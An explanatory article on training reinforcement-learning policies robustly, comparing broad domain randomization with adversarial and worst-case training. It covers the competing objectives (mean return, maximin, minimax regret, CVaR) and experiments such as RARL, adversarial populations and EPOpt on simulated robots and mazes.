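# Training reinforcement-learning policies on the hardest environments or on a broad range of them

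## What does "training on the hardest environment" mean, and what is the alternative?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward based on the result. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the learned rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations, to increase the total reward. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play Go and Atari games, and controllers for simulated and real robots.

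A policy that does well in the environment where it trained often does badly in one that differs slightly. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this in simulated control tasks, for instance when the robot's mass changed between training and testing. The usual remedy is to train in many environments. These can be a broad random sample, or training can concentrate on the environments where the policy currently does worst, on the view that a policy that copes with those will cope with the rest. The two approaches can produce very different policies. Part of the disagreement between their supporters is about terminology, since "hardest" has at least three meanings in this literature and "robust" has about as many.

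### A maze with movable walls

In a small grid maze, an agent starts on one square, sees only the few squares around it, and has to reach a goal. The designer can move the walls, the start and the goal, and each complete arrangement is a level. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) uses the same example, in which the level fixes where the goal and the obstacles are, while the way the agent moves and the reward stay the same in every level. For a robot, a level could be one setting of mass and friction. The task distribution is the set of levels a policy may face, with the probability of each.

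The return is the total reward from one attempt, with later rewards usually counting for less. Writing $\theta$ for a level, $\pi$ for a policy, $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ for a discount factor of at most 1, the expected return is

$$U_\theta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the maze gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The expected return on a level is then the share of attempts that reach the goal.

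The standard form of broad training is domain randomization, which means training on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, applied it to mazes in the most direct way, by placing the agent, the goal and the wall blocks on squares chosen uniformly at random. The algorithm updates the policy after its attempts, and the next attempt takes place in a new maze. With a robot, the designer chooses an interval for each physical parameter and draws a new value from it at every reset. The idea goes back to evolutionary robotics in the 1990s. It takes few resources, and the only design work is choosing the parameters and their ranges, though that choice matters a good deal. The method aims for good average performance and doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular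 awkward arrangement of walls.

The alternative is to choose training environments based on the policy's own results. An adversary here is any procedure that picks training levels or disturbances to make the current policy do badly by some measure. Unsupervised environment design (UED) is the wider family of methods that automatically choose or generate training levels in response to the current policy. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) similarly distinguishes domain randomization, which samples from a fixed generator, from adaptive methods, which use information gathered during training to change the distribution of levels. A drawback of adaptive methods is that they add a second shift to the training data, which already shift as the policy changes.

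### What to aim for and what to train on

"Training on the hardest levels" can refer to the objective, which defines what counts as a good policy over many levels, or to the sampling, which determines which levels the policy trains on. The two choices don't have to match. A designer who wants the highest average success across a set of mazes may still train mostly on difficult ones, because the policy has nothing left to learn from the easy ones. A designer who cares only about the worst case may sample broadly at the start, because an untrained policy that sees only the hardest mazes never reaches a goal and gets no reward to learn from.

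An objective is easy to confuse with a rule for choosing levels because it can be expressed as one. Dennis and colleagues proved that, when there are finitely many policies and levels, nearly any sensible ranking of policies can be rewritten as a ranking by weighted average return, where the weights on the levels may differ from policy to policy. The main condition, a mild one, is that a policy must rank below another if its best result is lower than the other's worst. The ordinary average uses the same weights for every policy. A worst-case ranking puts all the weight for each policy on the level where that policy scores lowest.

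But this theorem is about ranking finished policies. Only experiments can show whether a learning algorithm that trains on those levels ever reaches the top-ranked policy.

Sampling can also change what a policy learns when nobody intended to change the objective. Suppose every maze has a fork, and the goal lies to the left in 70 percent of deployment levels and to the right in the other 30 percent. The agent cannot see which, and has time to try only one side. The best available policy is to go left, which succeeds 70 percent of the time. If an adaptive method shows the two kinds of maze equally often, left and right score the same in training, and the policy may settle on the wrong one. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) analyses this problem, which arises when training levels differ from the deployment distribution in some property that the agent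 cannot determine in time, and proposes a correction that matches the training data back to the real odds. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the same tradeoff, in which a curriculum brings benefits but also biases the data.

### Four objectives and three policies

Let $P(\theta)$ be the probability of level $\theta$, and let $U^*_\theta$ be the highest return any policy could achieve on that level. Four objectives recur in this subject.

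Mean return is the average over the task distribution, and the aim is to make it as high as possible:

$$\max_\pi \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,U_\theta(\pi).$$

Maximin return makes the return on the lowest-scoring level as high as possible:

$$\max_\pi \min_\theta U_\theta(\pi).$$

Minimax regret replaces the return with the regret, which is the best return achievable on a level minus the return the policy gets there, and makes the largest regret as small as possible:

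$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \big[\,U^*_\theta-U_\theta(\pi)\,\big].$$

CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average result over the worst given fraction of levels, say the worst 10 percent. For a fraction $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\big[\,U_\theta(\pi)\;\big|\;U_\theta(\pi)\le y_\alpha\big],$$

where the cut-off $y_\alpha$ is the return that a share $\alpha$ of levels falls at or below. (With only a handful of levels the cut-off may land in the middle of one, and then only the needed part of that level counts.)

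Maximin and minimax regret do not contain $P(\theta)$, so they depend on which levels are possible but not on how likely each one is. This is attractive when nobody knows the probabilities, but it also means that a single odd level can determine which policy is chosen.

Consider three equally likely mazes. In the first two, a perfect policy always reaches the goal. In the third, a gate in front of the goal stays locked in four out of five attempts, so even a perfect policy succeeds only a fifth of the time. There are three policies to choose from.

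| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Mean return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | | | |
| Policy A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.43 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Policy B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Policy C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Policy A has the highest mean because its perfect record on level 1 outweighs its failures elsewhere. Policy C is best by maximin because its lowest score, 0.2, is the highest possible on level 3, but it scores only 0.3 on levels 1 and 2, which a better policy would always solve. Policy B is best by minimax regret because it is never more than 0.4 below the best possible score on a level, while A falls 0.7 short on level 2 and C falls 0.7 short on each of levels 1 and 2.

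The policy with the highest CVaR depends on the fraction of levels included. Over the worst third of levels, CVaR equals the lowest return, and C wins. Over the worst two thirds, B wins with an average of 0.325, against 0.25 for C and 0.15 for A. Over all the levels, CVaR equals the mean, and A wins. C leads for fractions below 50 percent, B leads from there to about 96 percent, and A leads above that. B therefore wins over almost half the range, though it has neither the highest mean nor the highest minimum. The pattern would differ with other numbers, but "CVaR" does not specify an objective unless the fraction is given.

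### Laplace, Wald and Savage

Before machine learning researchers took up the problem, statisticians and economists had long asked how to choose an action when its payoff depends on the state of the world and nobody knows the probabilities of the states. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND Corporation memorandum published in a book in 1954, compared the competing criteria for making this choice by the axioms, or general conditions, that each one satisfies. Dennis and colleagues applied this framework to reinforcement learning, treating policies as the actions and levels as the states.

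In their mapping, domain randomization corresponds to the principle of insufficient reason, which Milnor attributes to Laplace. This principle treats all states as equally likely when there is no reason to think otherwise, and maximises the average return. An adversary that minimises the policy's return corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin. Choosing levels by regret corresponds to Leonard Savage's minimax regret, which Sinn (1980) also credits to Niehans, whose work came three years before Savage's. CVaR doesn't match any of these three criteria because it needs a probability for each level.

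The old literature is useful because it had already found the weak spot of each criterion, and the three mazes show all of them.

The mean under equal probabilities depends on how the designer counts levels. If the designer adds an exact copy of level 2 to the list and makes the four levels equally likely, policy A's mean falls to 0.40 and B's rises to 0.46, so B ranks first even though the mazes and policies are the same. Duplicate levels don't affect rankings under maximin or minimax regret, and this property is one of Milnor's axioms. In domain randomization, "uniformly at random" means uniformly over the parameters the designer chose, so describing the same mazes differently would give a different distribution and perhaps a different winner.

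Maximin has a different fault. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, describe the central objection to it, which is that it judges actions by the state with the lowest payoffs, however low those payoffs are bound to be. When every possible payoff in one state is lower than every possible payoff in the others, the comparison between two actions depends on that state alone. This happened in the example above, where all three policies score lowest on level 3 because no policy can exceed 0.2 there, so levels 1 and 2 don't affect the result. If every policy received a flat bonus of 0.5 on level 3, the maximin winner would change from C to B, even though the bonus rewards no skill. The regrets would stay the same, because the best achievable return would also rise by 0.5. Puppe and Schlag also show that when payoffs don't overlap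 between the bad states and the good ones, Milnor's axioms also permit ignoring the bad states and judging by the good ones, so the axioms give no special support for focusing on the worst state in that case. In reinforcement learning, the extreme case is a level that no policy can solve, where every policy scores zero and maximin cannot distinguish between them.

How minimax regret ranks two policies depends on which other policies are possible. The table measures regret against the best return any policy could get. If A, B and C were the only policies, the best return on level 2 would be 0.6 and A's largest regret would be 0.3, below B's 0.4. So a fourth policy that nobody proposed using reverses the ranking of A and B. By Puppe and Schlag's axioms, a new option never changes the ranking under maximin, but the ranking under minimax regret is guaranteed to stay the same only if the new option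 is not the sole best in any environment. This matters in practice because the best achievable return is usually unknown, so training methods have to estimate it.

Dennis and colleagues still argue for regret, using two small payoff tables. In the first, one policy scores 0 on both levels and a rival scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin selects the first policy to avoid the loss of 1. In the second, a policy that succeeds everywhere earns 75, while five rivals that each fail somewhere earn 80 on average. Maximising the mean always selects one of the rivals, whatever the probabilities of the levels, because at least one of the five must average 80 or more. In both tables, minimax regret selects the policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. The argument is sound, but it assumes that such a policy exists and that the gap between success and failure is wide. Policies A, B and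 C satisfy neither assumption. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes minimax regret as a way to limit how far a policy can fall short in the least favourable case, and treats this as a different purpose from high average performance.

### Three senses of "hardest"

"The hardest level" can mean the level with the lowest return, the level with the highest regret, or a level where the policy has a low but nonzero success rate. All three depend on the current policy, so the hardest level changes during training.

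Policy A has its lowest return on level 3, where it never succeeds. Its regret is highest on level 2, where it succeeds in 30 percent of attempts and could succeed in all of them. Level 2 is also the only level that A solves some of the time. An adversary that minimised return would therefore keep choosing level 3, the locked gate, where the possible gain is 0.2, instead of level 2, where it is 0.7.

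Policy B, by contrast, gets its lowest return on level 3, which is also the level it rarely solves, succeeding in one attempt in twenty. Its regret is highest on levels 1 and 2.

A level can also have high regret even if the policy never solves it. Suppose a long labyrinth has a clear route to the goal that the current policy has never found. Its regret is 1, the maximum, but its success rate is 0, so the training algorithm has no successful attempt to reinforce. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) therefore favours levels that the policy solves sometimes but not always, and scores them by learnability, p(1-p), where p is the success rate. That score is highest when the policy succeeds half the time, so "rarely but sometimes" describes the difficult end of the levels it favours. Occasional success also does not prove that there is anything left to learn, since policy C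 solves level 3 a fifth of the time and can never do better.

"We trained on the hardest environments" can thus describe three different training sets. If the worst-scoring levels are all solvable and all have the same best return, the levels with the lowest return are also the ones with the highest regret. Random mazes and wide ranges of physical parameters do not usually meet that condition.

### What "robust" means depends on the test

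The same ambiguity applies to evaluating trained policies. A tester who reports average success over random mazes will correctly call A the best of the three policies, and one who reports success on the worst third of mazes will correctly choose C. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) note in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a robust policy may give up performance on many variants of an environment to avoid failing on a few. An average can easily hide this trade-off, and a worst-case figure leaves out the performance lost on the other variants.

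To measure performance on the tail, Rutherford and colleagues draw 10,000 random levels, keep the solvable ones, and run the trained policy ten times on each. They then select a given percentage of levels on which the policy did worst, run it on those levels again, and report the success rate from the second run. The second run is necessary because, with only ten attempts per level, some levels rank among the worst through bad luck, and scoring the policy on those same attempts would make it look worse than it is. Because each policy is scored on its own worst levels, two methods with the same score may be failing on quite different mazes.

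Earlier work on UED mostly tested policies on hand-designed mazes. Rutherford and colleagues object that such mazes are arbitrary and do not test the claim that a policy can handle its worst solvable cases. That seems right, but a random sample is also limited, because it is likely to miss levels that the generator rarely produces. A level with a probability of one in a million has about a 1 percent chance of appearing among 10,000 draws. Dennis and colleagues used hand-built mazes with much longer routes to the goal as their difficult test cases, and they note that placing blocks at random is very unlikely to produce a maze-like layout.

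Levels outside the training range need another separate test. Packer and colleagues built one for six simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a one-legged robot hop. In the training version, each physical parameter comes from an interval around its default value. In the extreme version, it comes from two other intervals, one below the training interval and one above it, so no test setting could have appeared in training. Tests inside the training range measure interpolation, and tests outside it measure extrapolation. Their experiments confirmed that extrapolation is harder. Zhao and colleagues formalize the same separation. They take the policy with the highest mean return under the training distribution and compute its mean return under a different one. When they ranked algorithms by each return, the algorithm that ranked first in training was not the best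 under the other distribution.

Maximin and minimax regret both take their worst case over the levels the designer listed, so they give no protection on levels outside that list. A hopping robot trained with the heaviest body in the range has, at best, a performance guarantee up to that weight.

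## What happens when an adversary picks the levels where the policy scores lowest?

Maximin training is older than deep reinforcement learning, and it works well in its original setting. If a problem has a finite list of situations, a computer can work out the best policy exactly, provided it knows the transition probabilities, which are the chances that an action in one situation leads to each possible next one. Engineers usually estimate these from data, and the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in the estimates. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) replaced the single estimate with a set of plausible transition models and sought the policy with the best return under the worst model in the set. This problem is called a robust Markov decision process.

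Take a robot that can cross a frozen pond or walk around it. The engineers estimate an 80 percent chance of arriving over the ice and 70 percent by the path, but they have few past trips to go on. The true figure could lie anywhere from 50 to 90 percent for the ice, and from 65 to 75 percent for the path. A planner that trusts the estimates sends the robot over the ice. A robust planner compares the low ends, 50 and 65, and sends it around. With many decisions in a row, the planner repeats this comparison at every step, working backwards from the end. If $V_t(s)$ is the best return that a policy can guarantee from situation $s$ at step $t$, and $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of possible transition models for action $a$ there, then

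$$V_t(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[\,r(s,a,s')+V_{t+1}(s')\,\big].$$

The minimum in the equation represents the adversary's choice, and an ordinary planner solves the same equation without it. Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that taking the minimum adds almost no computation when the sets of possible transition probabilities come from standard statistical confidence regions. In their path-planning example, the robust strategy gave a much shorter worst-case expected travel time, even with only a crude guess at the amount of uncertainty.

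The equation holds only if the adversary can choose a model separately for each situation and action. Iyengar calls this condition rectangularity and warns that it is not always appropriate. A rectangular adversary is stronger than one that picks a level. If the unknown is the friction of a floor, a level fixes one value for the whole attempt, while a rectangular adversary can make the floor slippery wherever the robot turns and sticky wherever it walks straight. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a shorter account of the same work, Nilim and El Ghaoui compare a model in which nature fixes the probabilities once with one in which they can change at every step. The fixed version is easier to fit to data but seems hard to solve, so they solve the changing version. Its worst case is at least as bad, so the resulting guarantee also holds for the fixed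 version, though it can be pessimistic.

### A second agent that pushes the robot

A simulated robot's joint angles and speeds are continuous, so its possible situations can't be checked one by one. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) therefore replaces the exact minimum with a second learning agent, an adversary that pushes the robot while it trains. The method, known as RARL, treats errors in the simulator as extra forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like a force against the direction of motion at the points of contact. The adversary's pushes stand in for such errors, so researchers don't have to list everything that might differ between training and use. Dennis and colleagues treat a full sequence of pushes as a level.

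At each time step, the policy and the adversary observe the same state and act at the same time. If the policy receives the reward $r$, the adversary receives $-r$. Training improves the policy for a number of iterations with the adversary fixed, then improves the adversary with the policy fixed, and repeats. The designers decide where the adversary can push and how hard. It could push a one-legged hopper on the foot, a two-legged walker on both feet, and the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, on the torso and both feet. Some of what the adversary learned is easy to interpret. When a cart was moving fast beneath an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the pole would fall unless the cart sped up further.

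Pinto and colleagues trained 50 RARL policies per task from different random starting points and compared them with policies trained by the same algorithm without an adversary. In tests with no disturbance, the best RARL policy beat the best plain policy by about 7 percent on the half-cheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and 8 percent on the walker (5,854 against 5,418). It scored slightly lower on the hopper (3,590 against 3,614) and on a swimming robot (354 against 358), and both methods scored 1,000 at balancing a pole. Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL scored higher on the four harder tasks.

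The tests with changed physics bear more directly on robustness. Both methods had trained at one default mass and friction. When the testers varied these, the RARL policies' scores fell less, and on the hopper and half-cheetah they scored well above the plain policies for most combinations. But the plain policies had trained on a single level, so the experiment shows that training with an adversary beats training with no variation. It did not test whether random pushes or random masses would have done as well.

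The limit on the adversary's force also affects the objective. Pinto and colleagues compare it to the fraction in CVaR, since a stronger adversary makes the policy train on worse outcomes. The analogy is loose because nobody measures which percentile the adversary has reached. Pinto and colleagues also warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the robot from achieving its task.

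### Levels that nobody can solve

The adversary's reward gives it no reason to avoid unsolvable levels, since the policy's score on them stays at the minimum however long it trains. In a maze where the agent moves only along rows and columns, two wall blocks are enough to seal off a goal in a corner. Mazes have no obvious equivalent of a force limit, because a few blocks can lower the score as much as a hundred.

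Such levels teach nothing because reinforcement learning works by comparing attempts. A standard algorithm changes the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $R$ is the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $b$ is the return the algorithm expected. Actions that led to better results than expected become more likely, and the others less so. If every attempt scores zero, then $R$ and $b$ are both zero and the policy stays as it is. In the long labyrinth a lucky attempt could still get learning started, but on an unsolvable level no attempt ever will. The adversary meanwhile already has the highest reward available, so its own training gives it no push towards other levels.

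Dennis and colleagues produced this collapse with the hopper. Their adversary added a torque, or turning force, to every joint at every time step. To make lowest-return training feasible, they first limited this torque to 0.1 of the robot's own strength, then raised the limit to 1.0 over 300 iterations. They then continued training with no other restraint on the adversary. At full strength it could make the task unsolvable, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. The policies from this run also did poorly at other masses and frictions. An adversary with the same powers but rewarded for regret kept the task feasible.

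A limit of 1.0 is clearly risky, since an adversary that can predict the robot's torques can cancel them exactly. The experiment used one robot and the kind of adversary strength that Pinto and colleagues had warned about three years earlier. It provides convincing evidence of the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often an adversary with a sensible limit produces the same result.

Choosing a limit on attack strength is hard because the disturbance an agent can withstand depends on where it is. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground an agent can recover from a strong disturbance, but on the bridge the same disturbance makes crossing virtually impossible, however long the agent trains. If a detour loses little reward, attacks near the bridge usefully teach the agent to take it.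 If the bridge is the only route, the attacks there have to stay weak. A single limit low enough for the bridge would make attacks too weak everywhere else.

Their solution is to limit the damage instead of the force. Let $Q_{\text{normal}}$ be the best return achievable from a given state and action without any attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable under the strongest attack, and $Q_{\text{attack}}$ the best achievable under the attack in question. The adversary may use that attack only if

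$$Q_{\text{attack}}\;\ge\;Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{normal}}-Q_{\text{worst}}).$$

If the best return is 10 normally and 0 under the strongest attack, setting $\alpha$ to 0.3 means that a policy adapted to the attack must still be able to earn 3. In a small grid world with that setting, ordinary robust planning over a large set of models avoided the path to the goal, while planning under the new rule reached the goal. So an overly strong adversary can also spoil a policy that a planner computes from a known model, even though the planner doesn't depend on a learning signal.

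For larger tasks nobody knows these values, so Schott and colleagues train a network to estimate how much return would remain at each attack strength. The protection depends on the accuracy of that estimate. With intermediate values of $\alpha$, their policies coped with a wide range of attack strengths and kept their normal performance. They did better than policies trained at one fixed strength or at strengths drawn uniformly at random. The second comparison is more informative because drawing strengths uniformly is a form of broad training.

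### Learning to beat one opponent

A policy trained against a bounded adversary can still learn the wrong behavior. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that has to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. The robot should learn that a strong wind may come from either side. But if the adversary always produces the same wind in the same state, the robot learns to lean against it and may topple once the wind stops. Adding random noise to the adversary's output doesn't help much, because the robot can still lean if the noise is small, and learns that gusts cancel out on average if the noise is large. A standard adversary network cannot represent a steady wind that could come from either side.

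Vinitsky and colleagues tested agents against adversaries from other training runs that differed only in their random seed. Agents trained against a single adversary scored well against it but very badly against adversaries from other runs, although all the adversaries had the same powers. A high reward at the end of adversarial training is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Agents trained against three adversaries still scored well against adversaries from other runs.

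In their population method, the policy faces one randomly chosen adversary in each attempt, and each adversary learns only from its own attempts. The adversaries get no explicit reward for being different, but they differ because they start from different random parameters and learn from different data. If the policy becomes good at countering one adversary, another can gain by pushing in a different way. Each adversary's actions are added to the robot's, but they are limited to ±0.25 while the robot's can reach ±1, so the robot keeps most of its strength.

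The experiment also included domain randomization, which makes it more useful here than the original RARL comparison. The randomized policies trained on masses and frictions drawn uniformly from set ranges, while the adversarial policies trained at the default physics, with the adversary's added actions as the only disturbance. Each figure below is the average reward over ten seeds on eight held-out tests, in which some body parts had the highest friction in the range and the rest had the lowest.

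| Task | No adversary | Domain randomization | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

On the hopper, training against three adversaries nearly matched domain randomization without access to the ranges of mass and friction, while training against one fell far short. On the ant, extra adversaries made almost no difference, and randomization was clearly best. A second set of tests varied mass and friction over the same ranges used to train the randomized policies. In those tests, the hopper policy trained against a single adversary scored 1,094, slightly below the 1,182 scored by the policy trained without one. Pinto and colleagues had seen gains from a single adversary, and Vinitsky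 and colleagues suspect the results differ because Pinto's team hand-picked the points of attack.

The half-cheetah result is unusual because domain randomization did worse than plain training. It did worse even over its own training ranges, scoring 3,864 against 5,659 for plain training. The policy had become good at low friction and poor elsewhere. The mean-return objective can't explain this, because the plain policy has a higher mean over those same ranges. The learning algorithm evidently got stuck at a worse policy, and Vinitsky and colleagues also attribute the result partly to optimization difficulties. When they changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5 times the default, domain randomization became the most robust method on this task too. Broad training thus depends on well-chosen ranges, much as adversarial training depends on a well-chosen force limit.

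On the hopper, results on the held-out tests improved as the number of adversaries rose to three, then generally declined as it rose to eleven. The total amount of experience stayed the same, so each adversary in a larger group had less to learn from. The decline may come from the policy practising against half-trained adversaries, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

### Training against the worst few

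When adversaries are drawn uniformly, the policy maximises its average result over the group, so weak adversaries count as much as strong ones. Training against only the single worst adversary would make the policy too pessimistic again. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, give the example of a helicopter controller that performs worse in realistic conditions in order to improve in physically impossible ones. They instead use the policy's average result against the worst few adversaries. With three out of ten, this is the CVaR at 30 percent, taken over adversaries instead of levels.

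In each round, Dong and colleagues' algorithm tests the current policy against all ten adversaries, finds the three that reduce its return the most, and trains only those three further. It then tests all ten again and trains the policy against whichever three are now the worst. Dong and colleagues also argue mathematically that a modest number of sufficiently different adversaries can approximate the true worst case. However, their main theorem gives only a lower bound on the size of such a set, which doesn't show that a small one is enough, so the support for using ten comes from their experiments.

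The hardest of these tests freezes the finished policy and trains a new adversary to defeat it. The scores below are normalized returns over ten seeds.

| Task | No adversary | One adversary | Ten, drawn uniformly | Ten, worst three only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

Training against the worst three adversaries did little harm to performance without disturbances. It gave the highest undisturbed scores on the hopper and half-cheetah, and 0.84 on the walker, compared with 0.85 for plain training and 0.43 for uniform sampling from the population. In a separate comparison on the hopper, training all ten adversaries in every round instead of the worst three lowered the score against a new adversary from 0.84 to 0.63.

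The advantage is less consistent with a different learning algorithm. The table shows policies trained with an algorithm called TRPO. When Dong and colleagues repeated the work with PPO, which Vinitsky and colleagues had used, training against one adversary did as well on the hopper as training against the worst three of ten (0.88 versus 0.87), and uniform sampling from the population scored only 0.68. The worst three still led on the half-cheetah and walker, though results varied widely between runs. Dong and colleagues did not test domain randomization, so their results compare ways of using adversaries but don't settle whether adversaries beat broad sampling.

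### When selecting for low return works

A recent experiment with pendulums makes that missing comparison on a small scale. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, reward the adversary for the damage it does per unit of effort. If $c_k$ is the policy's cost at step $k$ (low cost means good control) and $w_k$ is the adversary's force, the adversary tries to maximise

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k\gamma^k c_k\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k\gamma^k \lVert w_k\rVert^2\big]}.$$

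Doubling every push multiplies the denominator by four, so the adversary gains only if the cost more than quadruples. The force still has a fixed limit, but pushing at that limit no longer automatically helps the adversary. Lee and Lee trained twenty seeds per method and compared the results with those from RARL, randomized masses, and random sideways forces.

On a cart balancing two linked poles, where a fall ends the attempt, policies trained against the regulated adversary did best at every force tested. Under a constant sideways force of 4, their cost was 2.63, against 5.13 for RARL, and they fell in 8 percent of attempts. Policies trained with random forces often did better than those trained with RARL, whose adversary searches for the lowest return without regulation. They beat RARL at forces up to 2 and in eight of nine combinations of pole masses, and their average result over those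 combinations was statistically indistinguishable from the regulated adversary's.

On the easier single pole, where a fall doesn't end the attempt, the regulated adversary had no advantage. Plain RARL had the lowest cost under the strongest force, at 28.5 against 34.1, and randomized masses gave the best result in the worst mass setting. Lee and Lee suggest that regulation helps most where an unregulated adversary would do the most harm. The results on both tasks fit that explanation, but two pendulum tasks are limited evidence for a general rule.

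Selecting the levels with the lowest return can work if the adversary's powers are bounded, a good policy can still succeed on every level the adversary produces, and the opposition is varied enough that the policy can't succeed by learning to counter a single opponent. RARL's early gains came with bounded forces at carefully chosen points, and the hopper collapsed once the force limit reached the robot's own strength. A designer can check whether the levels are still solvable by training a new policy against the frozen adversary, although a failure to learn doesn't prove that they aren't. Training a new adversary against the frozen policy shows whether the policy has only learned to beat its old opponent. A policy that passes both tests still needs to be compared with one trained on random disturbances of similar size, which take much less computation to produce.

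## In robot control, does focusing on bad cases beat broad randomization?

When a robot's levels differ in physical parameters such as mass, friction or motor delay, a designer can focus on bad cases without a second agent that pushes the robot. The training program can draw settings just as domain randomization does, but update the policy only on the worst results. Comparing these two methods tests the focus on bad cases more directly than the experiments with pushing adversaries did, because those experiments also changed the kind of disturbance.

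### Keeping the worst tenth

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) described an early version of this method in *EPOpt*. In each round, the algorithm draws a batch of physical settings, runs the policy once in each, and passes only the tenth of runs with the lowest returns to an ordinary learning algorithm. The aim is a high CVaR at 10 percent, or at another fraction the designer chooses.

The worst tenth of attempts can differ a lot from the worst tenth of levels. Suppose a walking robot carries a light load in 900 of 1,000 sampled levels and a heavy load in the other 100. It falls in 5 percent of attempts with the light load and 40 percent with the heavy one. If it attempts each level once, it falls about 45 times with the light load and 40 times with the heavy load. More than half of the falls come from levels that the policy already handles well, and training on them does little to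 improve how it handles the heavy load.

Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, deal with two known faults of training for the worst results, a biased gradient and wasted data. The bias appears when a program selects attempts by their return and then hands them to an ordinary algorithm. If $y$ is the cut-off and $p_\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy produces attempt $\tau$, the direction that improves CVaR over attempts is

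$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-y)\,\nabla\log p_\pi(\tau)\;\big|\;R\le y\big].$$

An ordinary algorithm subtracts the expected return instead of $y$. This doesn't change the average update on a full batch, but it does once the good attempts are discarded. Suppose the cut-off is 40 and the kept attempts scored 10, 20 and 36. If the algorithm's expected return is their average, 22, it makes the actions behind the 36 more likely, even though that attempt was among the worst. The correct formula subtracts 40, so it makes the actions behind all three less likely.

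The bias disappears if the program selects whole levels by their expected return. The policy doesn't affect which masses the program draws, so raising the average return on the current worst levels also raises CVaR over levels, and an ordinary algorithm can do that without correction. Greenberg and colleagues proved this for meta-reinforcement learning, in which a policy adapts to a new level over a few practice attempts before it is scored. In practice, the program has to estimate each level's expected return from a handful of attempts, so bad luck still affects which levels it selects.

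The second fault is that most of the simulation is wasted. To train on 100 attempts from the worst tenth, the program has to simulate 1,000 and throw away 900. Greenberg and colleagues' own method, RoML, reduces this waste by shifting the sampling towards harder levels as training goes on.

### Predicting which levels will be hard

It takes less compute to predict the policy's result on a level than to run it there. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes MPTS, a 2025 method that trains a small neural network on the physical parameters of past training levels and the policy's result on each. Before each update, MPTS draws a pool of candidate levels and uses the network to score each one by how badly the policy is likely to do and how uncertain that estimate is. It then trains the policy on the highest-scoring levels.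 Because the score includes uncertainty, training still covers regions the network has little data on.

MPTS's predictions are rough. Their correlation with the real results stayed near 0.4 on a robot-arm task, and on a lunar landing game it peaked above 0.6 before settling near 0.3. But choosing a batch only requires a rough ranking, and prediction takes far less computation than simulation. On one walking task, testing twice as many levels as needed and keeping the half with the worse results took 1.35 times as long as uniform sampling. MPTS avoids those extra runs.

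Wang and colleagues compared MPTS with uniform sampling and with the plain worst-half method. In their meta-reinforcement-learning tasks, which varied the target position, speed or mass of simulated robots, MPTS improved the average return over the worst 10 percent of levels by more than 20 percent on every task. Its average return over all levels was close to uniform sampling's on the two walker tasks, slightly higher on one half-cheetah task and slightly lower on another. The worst-half method usually had the second-best return on the worst 10 percent of levels, but it reduced the average return over all levels on three tasks.

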